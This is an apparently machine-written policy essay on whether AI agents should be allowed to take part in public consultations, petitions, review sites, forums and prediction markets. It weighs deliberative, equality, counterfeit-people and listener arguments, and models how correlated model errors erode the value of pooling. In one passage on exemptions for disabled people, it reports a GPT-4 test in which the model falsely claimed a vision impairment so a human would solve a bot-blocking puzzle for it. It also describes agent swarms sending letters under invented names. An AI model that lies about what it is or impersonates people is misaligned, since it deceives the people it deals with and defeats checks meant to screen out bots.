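# Should AI Agents Be Allowed to Take Part in Online Deliberation and Markets?

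## The question, the venues and the possible rules

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can pursue a task and act online, by posting, submitting or trading, with some independence. Forums, petitions, review sites, public consultations and prediction markets were designed for human users, and the people who run them now have to decide whether to allow agents. Suppose a council plans to close a library. A resident gives a chatbot a few notes on why she uses the library, corrects the draft, signs the letter and sends it. Someone else sets up a group of agents, tells them which outcome to press for and leaves them to work. By the deadline the agents have sent the council several thousand letters, each worded differently and signed with an invented name, and nobody read any of them before they went out. A ban on AI-written letters would exclude the resident's letter along with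 the agents' letters, but a rule requiring only some human involvement would allow them all, because a person set up the agents.

### Agents, principals and degrees of autonomy

The word "agent" does little to distinguish these cases. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own steps and tool use. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) counts ordinary consumer chatbots as agents because most can now search the web. By that definition, the resident also used an agent.

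The cases differ in how much a person decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user, and grades it by the role the user keeps: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator, the most involved of the five, plans the work and calls on the agent for help, and so is nearly the opposite of the man with the thousand letters. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any moment. A consultant gives feedback while the agent does the planning and most of the work. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability, so a very able model that must check with its user before each step still has low autonomy. The resident's letter is therefore no less hers if she uses a more capable chatbot.

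Participation ranges from AI-assisted to autonomous. In AI-assisted participation, a person decides to take part and uses AI to draft, translate or submit. In autonomous participation, an agent chooses what to say or trade without a person approving each act. The difference depends largely on what the person approves. Reading and approving every comment counts as assisted participation, but approving a plan and then letting the agent post five hundred times does not. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) draws a similar line for democratic debate, between AI that makes it easier for citizens to take part and AI that replaces their judgement with its own. The distinction is hard to apply because a venue receives only the final submission, and someone who glanced at a draft for three seconds may send the same text as someone who rewrote it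 twice.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term comes from the law of agency, under which a broker, for example, can commit a client to a deal. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), software that acts for a human has legal consequences much as a human agent does, but without the means of identification and enforcement that the law developed for human agents. An agent that acts autonomously still has a principal. In the library case, the operator is the principal for every letter, and the problem is that the letters make one person's view look to the council like the views of several thousand people.

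### What each venue produces

How much that matters depends on what somebody does with the contributions afterwards.

A public consultation collects reasons and information for an official who will make a decision, and a forum collects them for its own members. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) sets out the theory behind such venues. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning that led to it, not from a tally of preferences. They ask participants to argue on roughly equal terms and to be open to changing their minds. Consultations fall well short of this, since they reach many people who never answer one another, but they still gather reasons. An argument that a drainage calculation contains an error is equally good whoever makes it, whereas testimony such as "My street floods every winter"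 is worth something only if it comes from someone who lives on the street.

A petition measures support by counting signatures. UK Parliament's *How petitions work* explains that only British citizens and UK residents may sign petitions on Parliament's site, once each. The government responds to petitions that reach 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers the subject for debate at 100,000. A signature contains no argument, so its value depends entirely on there being a supporter behind it.

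Review sites collect reports of people's experiences. The *Fake reviews guidance* from the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". By that definition, a review is not fake just because a diner had a chatbot write up a meal she actually ate, but an agent's review of a restaurant nobody visited is fake even if it happens to be accurate.

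In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The market's output is the price, which people read as a probability. Participants contribute by risking money, and it makes no obvious difference to the price whether they are human.

### How notice and comment works

Notice and comment, which US federal agencies use for most of their rules, is probably the most litigated and studied consultation procedure. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, breaks it into three steps. The agency first publishes a notice that gives the legal authority for the proposed rule and either its terms or a description of its subject. It then accepts written "data, views, or arguments" from interested persons, typically for thirty days. Finally, it considers the relevant material and issues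 the rule with a statement of its basis and purpose.

Courts enforce the last step. An agency must answer only significant comments, meaning those that raise a relevant point that, if accepted, would require changing the rule or cast doubt on the agency's position. Pure speculation does not qualify. If the agency ignores a significant comment, a court can set the rule aside.

An agency's duty to respond therefore depends on the substance of the comments, not their number. A single letter with a new and damaging fact obliges the agency to respond, and a million copies of "I oppose this" add nothing to that obligation. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site, says the process "is not a vote". However, the Administrative Conference of the United States (2021), in *Adoption of Recommendations*, advised agencies on handling mass and computer-generated comments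 and expressly left open what weight, if any, the number of comments on one side should carry. *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, defends mass comments by individuals on the grounds that they typically come with reasons and that borrowing a campaign group's wording is no worse than a company's paying professionals to draft its comment. On that view, the number of commenters is useful information for the agency, provided they are real people.

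The procedure is vulnerable in a way unrelated to voting, because someone has to go through every comment to find the significant ones. Identical form letters are easy to group, but thousands of letters that each say something slightly different are not. Researchers use the term "flooding" for a surge in the number or length of submissions that strains the body receiving them. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one because the remedies differ. A cap on the number of submissions, for example, does not limit their length.

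### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes and nothing if it fails trades at $0.62. A trader who thinks the bill has a 70% chance of passing buys it, because she expects an average payout of 70 cents for 62 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% pays 38 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the bill fails. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two sides balance. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) contrasts this with sports betting, where the gambling firm controls the odds. People interpret a price of $0.62 as a 62% chance that the bill will pass.

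That reading is an approximation. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that when traders maximise expected winnings, the price determines only a range for their average belief. If every trader stakes $100, a "yes" buyer gets about 161 contracts at $0.62 and a "no" buyer gets about 263 at $0.38. Each "yes" contract needs a matching "no", so 62% of the traders must be on the "yes" side. The price therefore implies only that this 62% believe the chance is above 0.62 and the other 38% believe it is below. If the "yes" side is barely convinced and the "no" side is certain of failure, the average belief is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 38%. If the "yes" side is certain and the "no" side is nearly persuaded, it is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.62, or about 86%, which makes the price the midpoint of the range.

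Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, that across a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief, though how close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. For most purposes, then, a price of 62 cents can be read as a 62% probability. The derivation still shows that the price depends on how much money is bet, not on how many traders bet it, so in this simple model an operator gains nothing by splitting $100 among a hundred agents. Correlated error, the tendency of participants who share a model or a source to be wrong together, could make the price less accurate.

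### The possible rules

A venue has roughly six options, from strictest to loosest.

1. Exclusion. The venue refuses whatever an agent submits. A broader version refuses anything that AI helped to write, which shuts out the resident too.
2. One submission per verified person. The target is the Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many participants in order to gain weight. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a distinct real person, could enforce the limit without revealing who the holder is. This rule does not actually keep agents out, since a person might hand an agent her one submission to use. It keeps out the other several thousand.
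3. Labelling. Agents may take part if their contributions carry a mark. The Administrative Conference recommended that agencies flag comments they have identified as computer-generated "to the extent feasible", a qualification that matters, because it also warned that agencies may struggle to tell such comments from human ones.
4. A separate channel. Agents get their own entrance, and the venue stores and weighs what comes through it apart from the rest. Regulations.gov already has an interface through which identifiable organisations can submit comments in bulk.
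5. Admission with an accountable principal. Agents take part on ordinary terms so long as somebody identifiable answers for them.
6. No rule. The US comment process comes close to this as far as identity goes: GAO, the federal audit office, found that the governing statute neither makes commenters identify themselves nor makes agencies check.

The order is rough, since some people would find naming a principal more demanding than attaching a label. A venue can also combine several of these rules.

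Accountability requires tying every action an AI takes to some human principal, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call "thin identification" in *How to Count AIs*. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) splits this task into two links, from the action to the agent and from the agent to a definite legal person, and both have to hold. A link to the agent alone does little for accountability, because an agent under sanction can potentially copy itself and get new credentials, which a human cannot easily do (*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the proposed identity schemes too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale.

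### Why "at all" matters

Five of the six options let agents take part in some way, and exclusion is the exception. To justify a condition of entry, a venue has to show that the condition reduces a harm, such as flooding or false attribution (submitting a statement under the name of an invented person, or of a real one who did not agree to it), without unacceptable drawbacks. A ban needs a stronger justification, because it also shuts out an agent that submits one accurate, labelled comment for a principal who has given his name.

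One argument for a ban could be that an agent can never contribute what a venue is trying to collect. This is persuasive for a petition signature that no person asked for, but much less so for a consultation in which an agent has found an error in a drainage calculation. Another could be that operators will remove labels and borrow credentials until every milder rule fails. That may be true, but a ban also has to be enforced, and in one respect it is harder to enforce than a cap on submissions per person. The cap requires a venue to recognise people, while the ban requires it to recognise agents, including those that work through a real person's account.

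A ban on agents usually takes away only a tool, and the operator can still write their own letter. But someone who cannot manage the web form unaided, or who writes the official language badly, may be unable to take part without an agent, and the venue then has to justify excluding a person.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Arguments from principle can help decide who has a claim to be heard, which data can't settle, but they can't show how many agents are taking part. Formal models work out what would follow if, say, half the traders in a market relied on the same AI model, and their results are only as good as such assumptions. Case reports prove that automated comments have flooded consultations. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they cover only the operations that were caught. Counts across agencies and countries come closer to a rate, but they depend on first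 deciding which submissions involved AI, and that step is often unreliable.

Experiments can isolate a cause, but their settings are artificial. Records from platforms and exchanges cover real users and real money but usually lack a comparison group, so when a forum changes after banning AI answers, it is hard to know what else changed at the same time. Tests of enforcement show whether a rule holds against the tools available at the time, and they go out of date faster than the other kinds of evidence. Legal texts establish what legislators and regulators chose, but other evidence is needed to judge whether those choices worked.

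## Arguments from principle about who may take part

### People who answer to one another

The theory of deliberation supplies one reason to keep agents out, although the people who developed it were not thinking about agents. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with it, wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail over coercion and bargaining power, in the summary that *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) gives. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, connect online debate to a related ideal from John Rawls: citizens should justify political decisions with reasons that others, as free and equal people, can reasonably accept or reject. Both philosophers had in mind people who owe one another an explanation. The argument for exclusion builds on that:

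1. Deliberation makes a decision legitimate because the people arguing about it answer to one another, may change their minds and then live with the result.
2. An agent acting autonomously does not live with the result, and nobody can hold it to what it wrote.
3. So its contributions add no legitimacy, and a deliberative venue may refuse them.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, come close to holding this view. They think democracy serves several values, including participation, meaning the civic virtue people develop by taking part in politics, and transformation, meaning the way people's preferences shift when they engage with opponents. Both require a person to be present. They also suspect that successful deliberation depends on people meeting face to face. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a more practical objection in *What Happens When the Bots Compete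 for Your Love?* (2024), where he writes that spending time trying to change a propaganda bot's opinions is pointless because the bot is not open to persuasion.

Harari's complaint applies to an agent instructed to defend a position, but it also applies to a hired lobbyist. An agent without such instructions may have the opposite fault. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with people when they should challenge them.

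The better reply is that Habermas's standard judges arguments by their content, whoever makes them, so it gives no reason to exclude an agent that has found the error in the drainage calculation. People who respond to a consultation also rarely answer one another, so there is seldom an exchange for an agent to disrupt.

This argument is strongest for a forum or a citizens' assembly, where members answer one another. It applies to labelled agents as much as to disguised ones, since a label does not give an agent a stake in the decision. It shows that an agent should not count as one of the deliberators, but not that agents should be banned. A forum could accept the argument and still let an agent post a correction, much as it might hear from an engineer who lives in another town. The danger grows as agents take over more of the discussion. Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) distinguishes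 AI that supports a human discussion, AI that joins one and AI that replaces one, and links the third to people losing the power to shape their own society.

### Equal voice

Lazar and Manuali argue that democratic procedures affirm the equal standing of everyone who has a say, even though actual influence will never be equal. On that view, if someone with a thousand agents can speak a thousand times almost as easily as once, a venue that accepts all thousand contributions as separate voices gives that person a standing that nobody else has. Enríquez and colleagues hold a version of this view. They include equality among their principles for AI in democratic debate, and take it to require that no "individual, bot, or elite group" dominates.

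People did not have an equal voice even before agents arrived. Town halls favour those with free evenings, confidence and rhetorical skill, and Goldberg and colleagues describe platforms on which small groups of extreme users crowd out a moderate majority. But existing inequality is a poor reason to add more. Affordable agents might reduce it, and Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, expect highly capable agents to become affordable and widely accessible, although they accept that people who spend more on computing may get better ones. Yet if everyone had a thousand agents, the official reading the letters would be no better informed about the town and would have far more to read.

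This argument is weak as a case for excluding agents because it objects to how often one person speaks. A resident who sends one letter through one agent takes no one else's share of the official's attention. The natural remedy is therefore a cap per person, and some deliberation platforms already limit how often anyone may comment so that prolific users cannot take over. Labelling letters as sent by agents is not enough, because a thousand labelled letters still fill the inbox. If the labels also name whom each agent represents, the official can group one person's letters and read them as a single submission.

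The argument from equal voice also depends on how a venue weighs contributions. A thousand false signatures on a petition directly change the count. In a US rulemaking, the number of comments does not add to the agency's duty to respond, so the unfairness is in how much of the agency's reading time one person has taken up. The argument is weaker for prediction markets, which are not meant to give participants an equal voice.

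### Counterfeit people

In *The Atlantic* in May 2023, Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind at Tufts University, argued that the law should treat AI agents that pass as human like counterfeit money. He called them "counterfeit people" and wanted to ban both making them and "passing along" the counterfeits. He proposed a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying equipment can recognise. Anyone who disabled it would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable when others misused their products. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes the essay at length.

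The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reduced the essay to a short argument:

1. If something risks destroying democracy or freedom, the law should forbid it and severely punish those who create the risk.
2. Counterfeit people risk destroying both.
3. So the law should forbid them and severely punish their makers.

Dennett mostly defends the claim about risk. People tend to trust whatever behaves like a person. Once counterfeit people are common, nobody can assume that a correspondent is real, and trust declines even between real people. The companies and governments that control the technology can use that misplaced trust to manipulate people. Some citizens get tired of checking and stop paying attention, and democracy loses the informed consent that Dennett thought it depended on.

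Several of Dennett's readers accused him of inconsistency. His best-known idea, the "intentional stance", is that people can often predict a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and that a system they can reliably predict this way does have them. A chatbot that passes the test would then seem not to be a counterfeit. Danaher rejects this objection, as did the philosopher David Wallace in the Daily Nous discussion. Having beliefs does not make something a person, and Dennett never claimed that it did. Danaher adds that much of the worry would remain even if the agents were people in every respect, because a powerful owner could still control large numbers of them.

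Other objections are stronger. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist, and Danaher credits him with the point that democracy depends on the consent of the governed, whether or not they are well informed. Danaher also notes that the essay's prediction of harm holds only if manipulative uses of person-like AI far outweigh helpful ones, such as tutoring. Reflection on personhood cannot show that they will.

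Dennett's comparison with money was too simple. Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, distinguished coins of debased metal, which destroyed trust once people discovered them, from sound coins struck by someone other than the king, which mainly threatened the king's control. Danaher suspects that some of the hostility to AI among educated people resembles the king's. He cites studies in which less skilled workers gained most from AI, which reduced the advantage of the well educated. In a consultation, a fluent and well-organised letter used to mark its writer as educated. An official who dislikes AI-drafted letters may be objecting more to the loss of that signal than to a threat to democracy. Danaher grants that this does not answer the fear of manipulation.

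The argument covers only disguised agents. Harari says AIs are "welcome to join many conversations" if they identify themselves, and he would ban the ones that pretend to be human. He thinks people who argue with a disguised bot "lose twice", because they waste time and reveal things about themselves that help the bot sway them. Dennett's watermark implies the same limit, since an AI marked as one deceives nobody about what it is. The library resident who signs her own letter is a real person, whoever drafted it, but the several thousand invented signatories are counterfeit people. A rule against false names would prohibit their signatures without mentioning AI.

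Enforcing such a rule could still burden everyone. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future*, Harari has suggested that people should have to sign a piece of paper in a physical building to open a social media account.

### What listeners stand to gain

The case for admission can begin with the audience, which avoids having to decide whether agents have rights.

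1. The readers of a forum or consultation have an interest in hearing relevant facts and good reasons.
2. A fact is no less true, and a reason no less good, because an agent produced it.
3. Agents can produce some that people have missed.
4. So a venue that refuses them all harms its own readers.

A related idea in free-speech law is that protection extends to listeners as well as speakers. The philosophical support comes from theorists who value democracy for the quality of its decisions. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that inclusive groups can outperform groups of experts because they are cognitively diverse, meaning that their members see a problem in different ways. Nobody knows beforehand whose perspective will help, so letting everybody in is the safest way to include it.

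Landemore's reasoning supports only a limited place for agents. It values newcomers because they see things differently, and a thousand agents running on one model may see things in much the same way. The political theorist Benson has replied to Landemore that the gains from diversity diminish as it increases. With copies of one model, those gains would presumably run out almost at once. Giving the agents different opinions may not help for long, since *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites work in which agents with distinct political positions drifted during a debate towards the views their model already favoured. The listeners' argument is therefore strongest for admitting the first agent to read the drainage report, and gives almost no reason to admit the five-hundredth.

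Listeners also care about things other than reasons, such as testimony from people who live on the street that floods. Participation can also send what Lazar and Cuéllar call "costly signals" of commitment. If three hundred people each give up an evening to write to the council, their letters are better evidence of commitment than three hundred letters written without effort. Lazar and Cuéllar also expect many readers to leave if they come to think that they might as well be talking to a bot. The audience would then lose those people's reasons, and its interest would favour exclusion. So this argument counts against rejecting an agent's honest, labelled contribution merely because of its origin. It does not support disguise, because readers cannot judge testimony without knowing its source.

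### People who cannot take part unaided

Another argument for admission is that AI can lower some of the barriers that keep people from taking part when they have a right to. Weinberg lists distance, disability, care responsibilities and belonging to a linguistic minority, and Enríquez and colleagues add shift work. AI can caption a meeting, translate a notice or explain a technical document in plain language. Lazar and Manuali, who oppose AI representatives, still think that language models could help citizens who struggle with the national language or need complicated advice that government websites do not give. Where people depend on such help, a venue needs a much better reason to ban it than dislike of machine-written prose.

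This is reason enough to reject a rule against AI-assisted writing, at least while the people it helps have no alternative. It is a weaker reason to allow autonomous agents, because someone who needs a translation already has something to say, and a translator doesn't have to decide what it is.

Lack of time is a harder case. A nurse on night shifts may write the language well but have no free evening before the deadline. Help with drafting saves her an hour. An agent that reads the proposal, works out how it affects her and responds would save her much more, but the more of this work it does, the less of the response is hers.

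A venue might answer that it can remove the barriers itself, with longer deadlines, a telephone line or staff who write down spoken comments. Where it has done so, a restriction on agents does much less harm. Weinberg observes that institutions are often the bottleneck, since better tools matter little unless organisers redesign the process around excluded groups. He also reports that early evidence on the tools is mixed.

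A venue that bans AI agents but makes an exception for disabled people must either believe everyone who asks for the exception or demand proof. In a test of GPT-4 that Harari recounts, the model asked a worker on an online hiring site to solve a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely said that it had a vision impairment.

### Staff, lawyers and lobbyists

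Companies, unions and charities can speak only through someone else, and venues accept this. The argument is that a venue that accepts an organisation's comment from a hired writer, who may not believe it, has no principled reason to refuse the same comment from an AI agent under the same instructions. Lazar and Cuéllar note that citizens already delegate to parties, elected leaders, agencies and lawyers, and they see no decisive reason to exclude AI agents entirely. They imagine civic groups using agents to represent a community in proceedings that the groups lack the staff to follow. A ban would take this option away from a tenants' group with no other representation, while an industry association could still use its lobbyists.

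The obvious reply is that people differ from agents in ways that matter to the venue. A lobbyist can refuse an instruction, can lose a job or a licence for lying, and can write only so many letters a day. Lazar and Cuéllar themselves warn against assuming that people may delegate to an agent whatever the law lets them delegate to a person, given agents' speed, endurance and capacity to coordinate. These differences are a good reason to require a named organisation to answer for what its agent submits, but a weaker reason to refuse the submission, since a tenants' group that signs its comment puts its reputation behind it, as it would with any other comment.

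The claim about fairness is less secure. A ban that everyone obeys does favour whoever can pay people to write, but admitting agents freely may favour whoever can pay for the most agents. Danaher expects the owners of AI systems to gain the most from AI. Which effect is larger depends on prices and on the cap, if there is one.

### Agents as delegates

A more ambitious proposal would give each person an agent that takes part on her behalf when she is absent. Lazar and Manuali criticise this idea but first acknowledge its appeal, since politicians often represent their voters badly and a well-designed agent might track one person's preferences more faithfully than any politician could. Some researchers have tried to train models to predict individuals' political choices, using survey data from Brazil's 2022 election.

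Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, built the idea into a public website. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her, and uses the written memory to write an opinion. It also ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and a voting rule picks the winner. The user need not know that any particular discussion took place. She can edit everything afterwards, and a weekly email tells her about one of her agent's recent actions.

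The objection to such a delegate is that it may form the view itself:

1. A delegate represents someone by conveying a view that she holds or has authorised.
2. On a question she has never considered, her agent has to construct the view from a general profile and its model's habits.
3. So on that question the agent's opinion represents nobody, though it carries her name.

Low and colleagues found signs that agents' opinions can reflect the model's own leanings in place of the user's. They measured how similar the wording of opinions was within each discussion. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously had an average similarity of 0.745, against 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the same few words, though nearly all the agents had substantial memories of their users. Longer memories did not make opinions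 more distinctive. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as alike (0.747). However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people can sincerely agree, so similarity is an imperfect sign of misrepresentation.

Defenders can appeal to an older account of representation, in which a member of parliament may form views on questions her voters have never considered and still represent them, because they chose her and can remove her. On that account, an agent need not copy its user's opinion if she authorised it and can correct it. But this works only if users really check their agents. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked. When voters don't watch their representative, her opponents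 and journalists still do, but nobody else watches a private agent. The objection therefore holds for agents that nobody supervises, but not for an agent whose user has told it her position on the question and approves what it sends.

If an agent could predict, word for word, the letter a resident would have written about the library, the council would learn exactly what it would have learned from her. But she would not have worked out her view or heard a neighbour's reason for closing the building, and Lazar and Manuali think much of democracy's value lies in doing these things. They add that people who lose have little reason to accept an outcome that opaque proxies produced. Lazar and Cuéllar are especially wary of using agents to stand in for minorities who would otherwise be absent, which they call an "ersatz substitute" for including them. These losses matter greatly in a forum or an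 assembly, but much less in a consultation that mainly collects information.

### Could an agent have a claim of its own?

The arguments for admission so far all rest on human interests. An agent might have its own claim to take part if it had moral standing, meaning that its interests mattered for their own sake, and if everyone whose interests a decision affects had a right to be heard. Harari rejects any such claim because he holds that free speech is a human right that should be reserved for humans. This states a position without arguing for it, and it would not persuade anyone who thinks some AI systems have interests.

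Danaher's distinctions are more useful. An AI system could have beliefs and goals without having moral standing, so sophisticated behaviour does not establish a claim to take part. Moral standing would not be enough either. Foreign visitors have full moral standing but may not sign a petition to the UK Parliament, because that right comes from membership of a political community. Lazar and Cuéllar describe the aim of democratic inclusion as engaging "all and only" those entitled to participate, and they treat AI agents throughout as instruments for those people. Even if one agent had a claim to a voice, it is unclear whether ten copies of it would have ten. None of these writers defends such a claim for present systems, and a venue can write its rules without settling the question.

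### What the arguments settle, and what they leave to evidence

A venue can justify a few rules without data. It can forbid agents to sign as invented people without first finding out how often they do, because the case for admitting agents doesn't depend on false names and readers who have to judge testimony have good reason to object to them. It can also refuse to count a thousand submissions from one principal as a thousand supporters. And it has no reason in principle to turn away a resident who corrected and signed a letter her chatbot drafted, since a person is answerable for that letter.

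The petition and the review site are also easy cases, because the listeners' argument doesn't justify letting an agent sign or review with no supporter or customer behind it. The arguments about deliberation and equality hardly apply to markets, where traders owe one another no justification and their influence depends on how much money they trade. The public still has an interest in accurate prices, and only evidence can show whether agents make prices more accurate or add correlated errors.

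The remaining case is the labelled, autonomous agent in a forum or consultation, where the principles do conflict. Whether to admit such agents depends on how often they contribute something that people missed, whether people leave when agents arrive and, most of all, whether the labels stay on. If operators can remove labels without consequence, readers must treat every contribution as possibly disguised. Dennett's and Harari's argument, which otherwise gives no reason to restrict honest agents, then becomes a reason for stricter rules on all agents.

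## What models predict when many AI participants join

Formal models can predict how ten thousand extra participants would affect a vote, a pile of letters or a market price before any agents arrive. The predicted effects are often dramatic, and usually most of their size comes from one assumption.

### Pooling many judgements

The oldest of these models seems to favour letting everybody in. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting between two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that they vote independently. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) restates his result, the Condorcet jury theorem. As an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises steadily towards 1.

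If each of M voters is independently right with probability p, the chance of exactly k correct votes is (M choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k). The chance that the majority is right is the sum of this over every k greater than M/2. With p = 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. By this arithmetic, a majority vote of ten thousand such agents would almost always be right.

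The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a drainage calculation contains an error. Whether a town should keep its library may not be such a question. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 voters is right about 2% of the time.

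Independence matters most, and agents that run on the same model plainly lack it. Let r be the correlation between two participants' errors. It is 0 if one participant's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If each judgement has error variance V, the average of n independent judgements has variance V/n, while the average of n correlated ones has variance V × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Averaging n correlated judgements is therefore only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.1, ten thousand agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones (10,000/1,000.9). The first hundred are equivalent to 9.2, and the other 9,900 together add less than one. However many agents join, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r.

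*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. A majority vote among nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The models' majority was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions.

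Rewording the prompt and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the correlation between agents, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it. Two models from the same developer were only slightly more alike than two from different developers, so running agents on models from several developers makes them only slightly more independent.

Panels of people did better in Kohli's data, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. But the comparison favors people because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, so mistakes that most people share were not counted.

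In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. They compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A third is probably too low a baseline, because some wrong answers attract people and models alike. They also found that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, which is harder to explain away. Better agents may therefore be less independent of one another.

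Pooling can still help a little. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three AI classifiers meant to distinguish members of the public from other speakers at council meetings. Individually, they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's jury theorem under weak correlation. But three independent classifiers of that quality would have reached about 94%, so the correlation eliminated most of the possible gain.

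### What a few different agents can add

People have shared blind spots too, and a few agents with different ones might improve the group. Landemore's case for inclusive groups draws on a similar idea, a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows that, under certain conditions, a group of problem solvers picked at random from a large pool beats a group of the individually best, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. The theorem requires solvers who get stuck in different places, and it is unclear whether agents do.

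How much agents help also depends on how much weight the venue gives them. Suppose 100 people make judgements whose errors correlate at 0.1, so together they are worth 9.2 independent judgements. Then 10,000 agents join whose errors correlate at 0.4, close to Kohli's figure, so together they are worth 2.5. Assume that each agent is as accurate as one person and that the agents' errors are uncorrelated with the people's. If an official averages all 10,100 judgements equally, the agents dominate the average and the result is worth about 2.5, nearly three quarters less than the people's judgements alone. If the official treats the agents as a single block with about a fifth of the total weight, the result is worth 11.7, which is better than the people alone. Ten agents would do nearly as well as 10,000, since they are worth 2.2.

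The example assumes that the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, which is too favorable because models learn from what people write. It may underrate agents by assuming that each is only as accurate as one person, which forecasting contests can test. The advice to weigh agents as a block holds if either assumption changes. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), on combining algorithms that infer causes from data, reaches the related conclusion that adding an expert to a group of similar algorithms can be expected to diversify it far more than adding more algorithms.

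A vote can also discard a correct answer that someone in the group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Fifteen random guesses among four options would also include the correct one about 99% of the time, so the 98.4% is less impressive than it looks. But an official who can look up the statute can recognise a single correct answer that a vote would discard. The models in this section therefore give more support to agents that submit reasons somebody can check than to agents that submit only verdicts.

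Participants may still not choose a healthy mixture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied firms that can rank job applicants either with a shared algorithm or with their own less accurate judgement. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, yet all of them can end up worse off when they all do, because a second firm working from the same list inherits the first firm's errors. A consultation could suffer in the same way if residents each sensibly pick the best available chatbot. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a firm upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and judges that monoculture there poses no grave risk. But it leaves other models of monoculture open, and participants in a consultation, unlike firms in a hiring market, do not compete for the same candidates.

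### Effort as a measure of how much people care

Officials often want to know how strongly people feel as well as how many object. Asking people isn't enough, since anyone can claim to care a great deal. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, argues that people therefore show how much they care by doing things that take time and effort, such as writing letters, signing petitions or going to meetings. This assumes that a person writes only if the issue matters more to her than the effort of writing.

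Suppose a council plans to close a library and remove a bus shelter, and 1,000 residents oppose each plan. To stop the library closure, 300 of its opponents would give up £50 worth of their time and the other 700 only £2 worth. To save the shelter, 20 would give up £50 worth and the other 980 only £2 worth. If writing a letter takes an evening that people value at £20, the council receives 300 letters about the library and 20 about the shelter, and correctly concludes that the library matters more. If AI reduces the time needed to £1 worth, the council receives 1,000 letters about each, which shows how many people oppose each plan but not how strongly. If agents also write letters that nobody asked for, the count no longer shows how many people are opposed.

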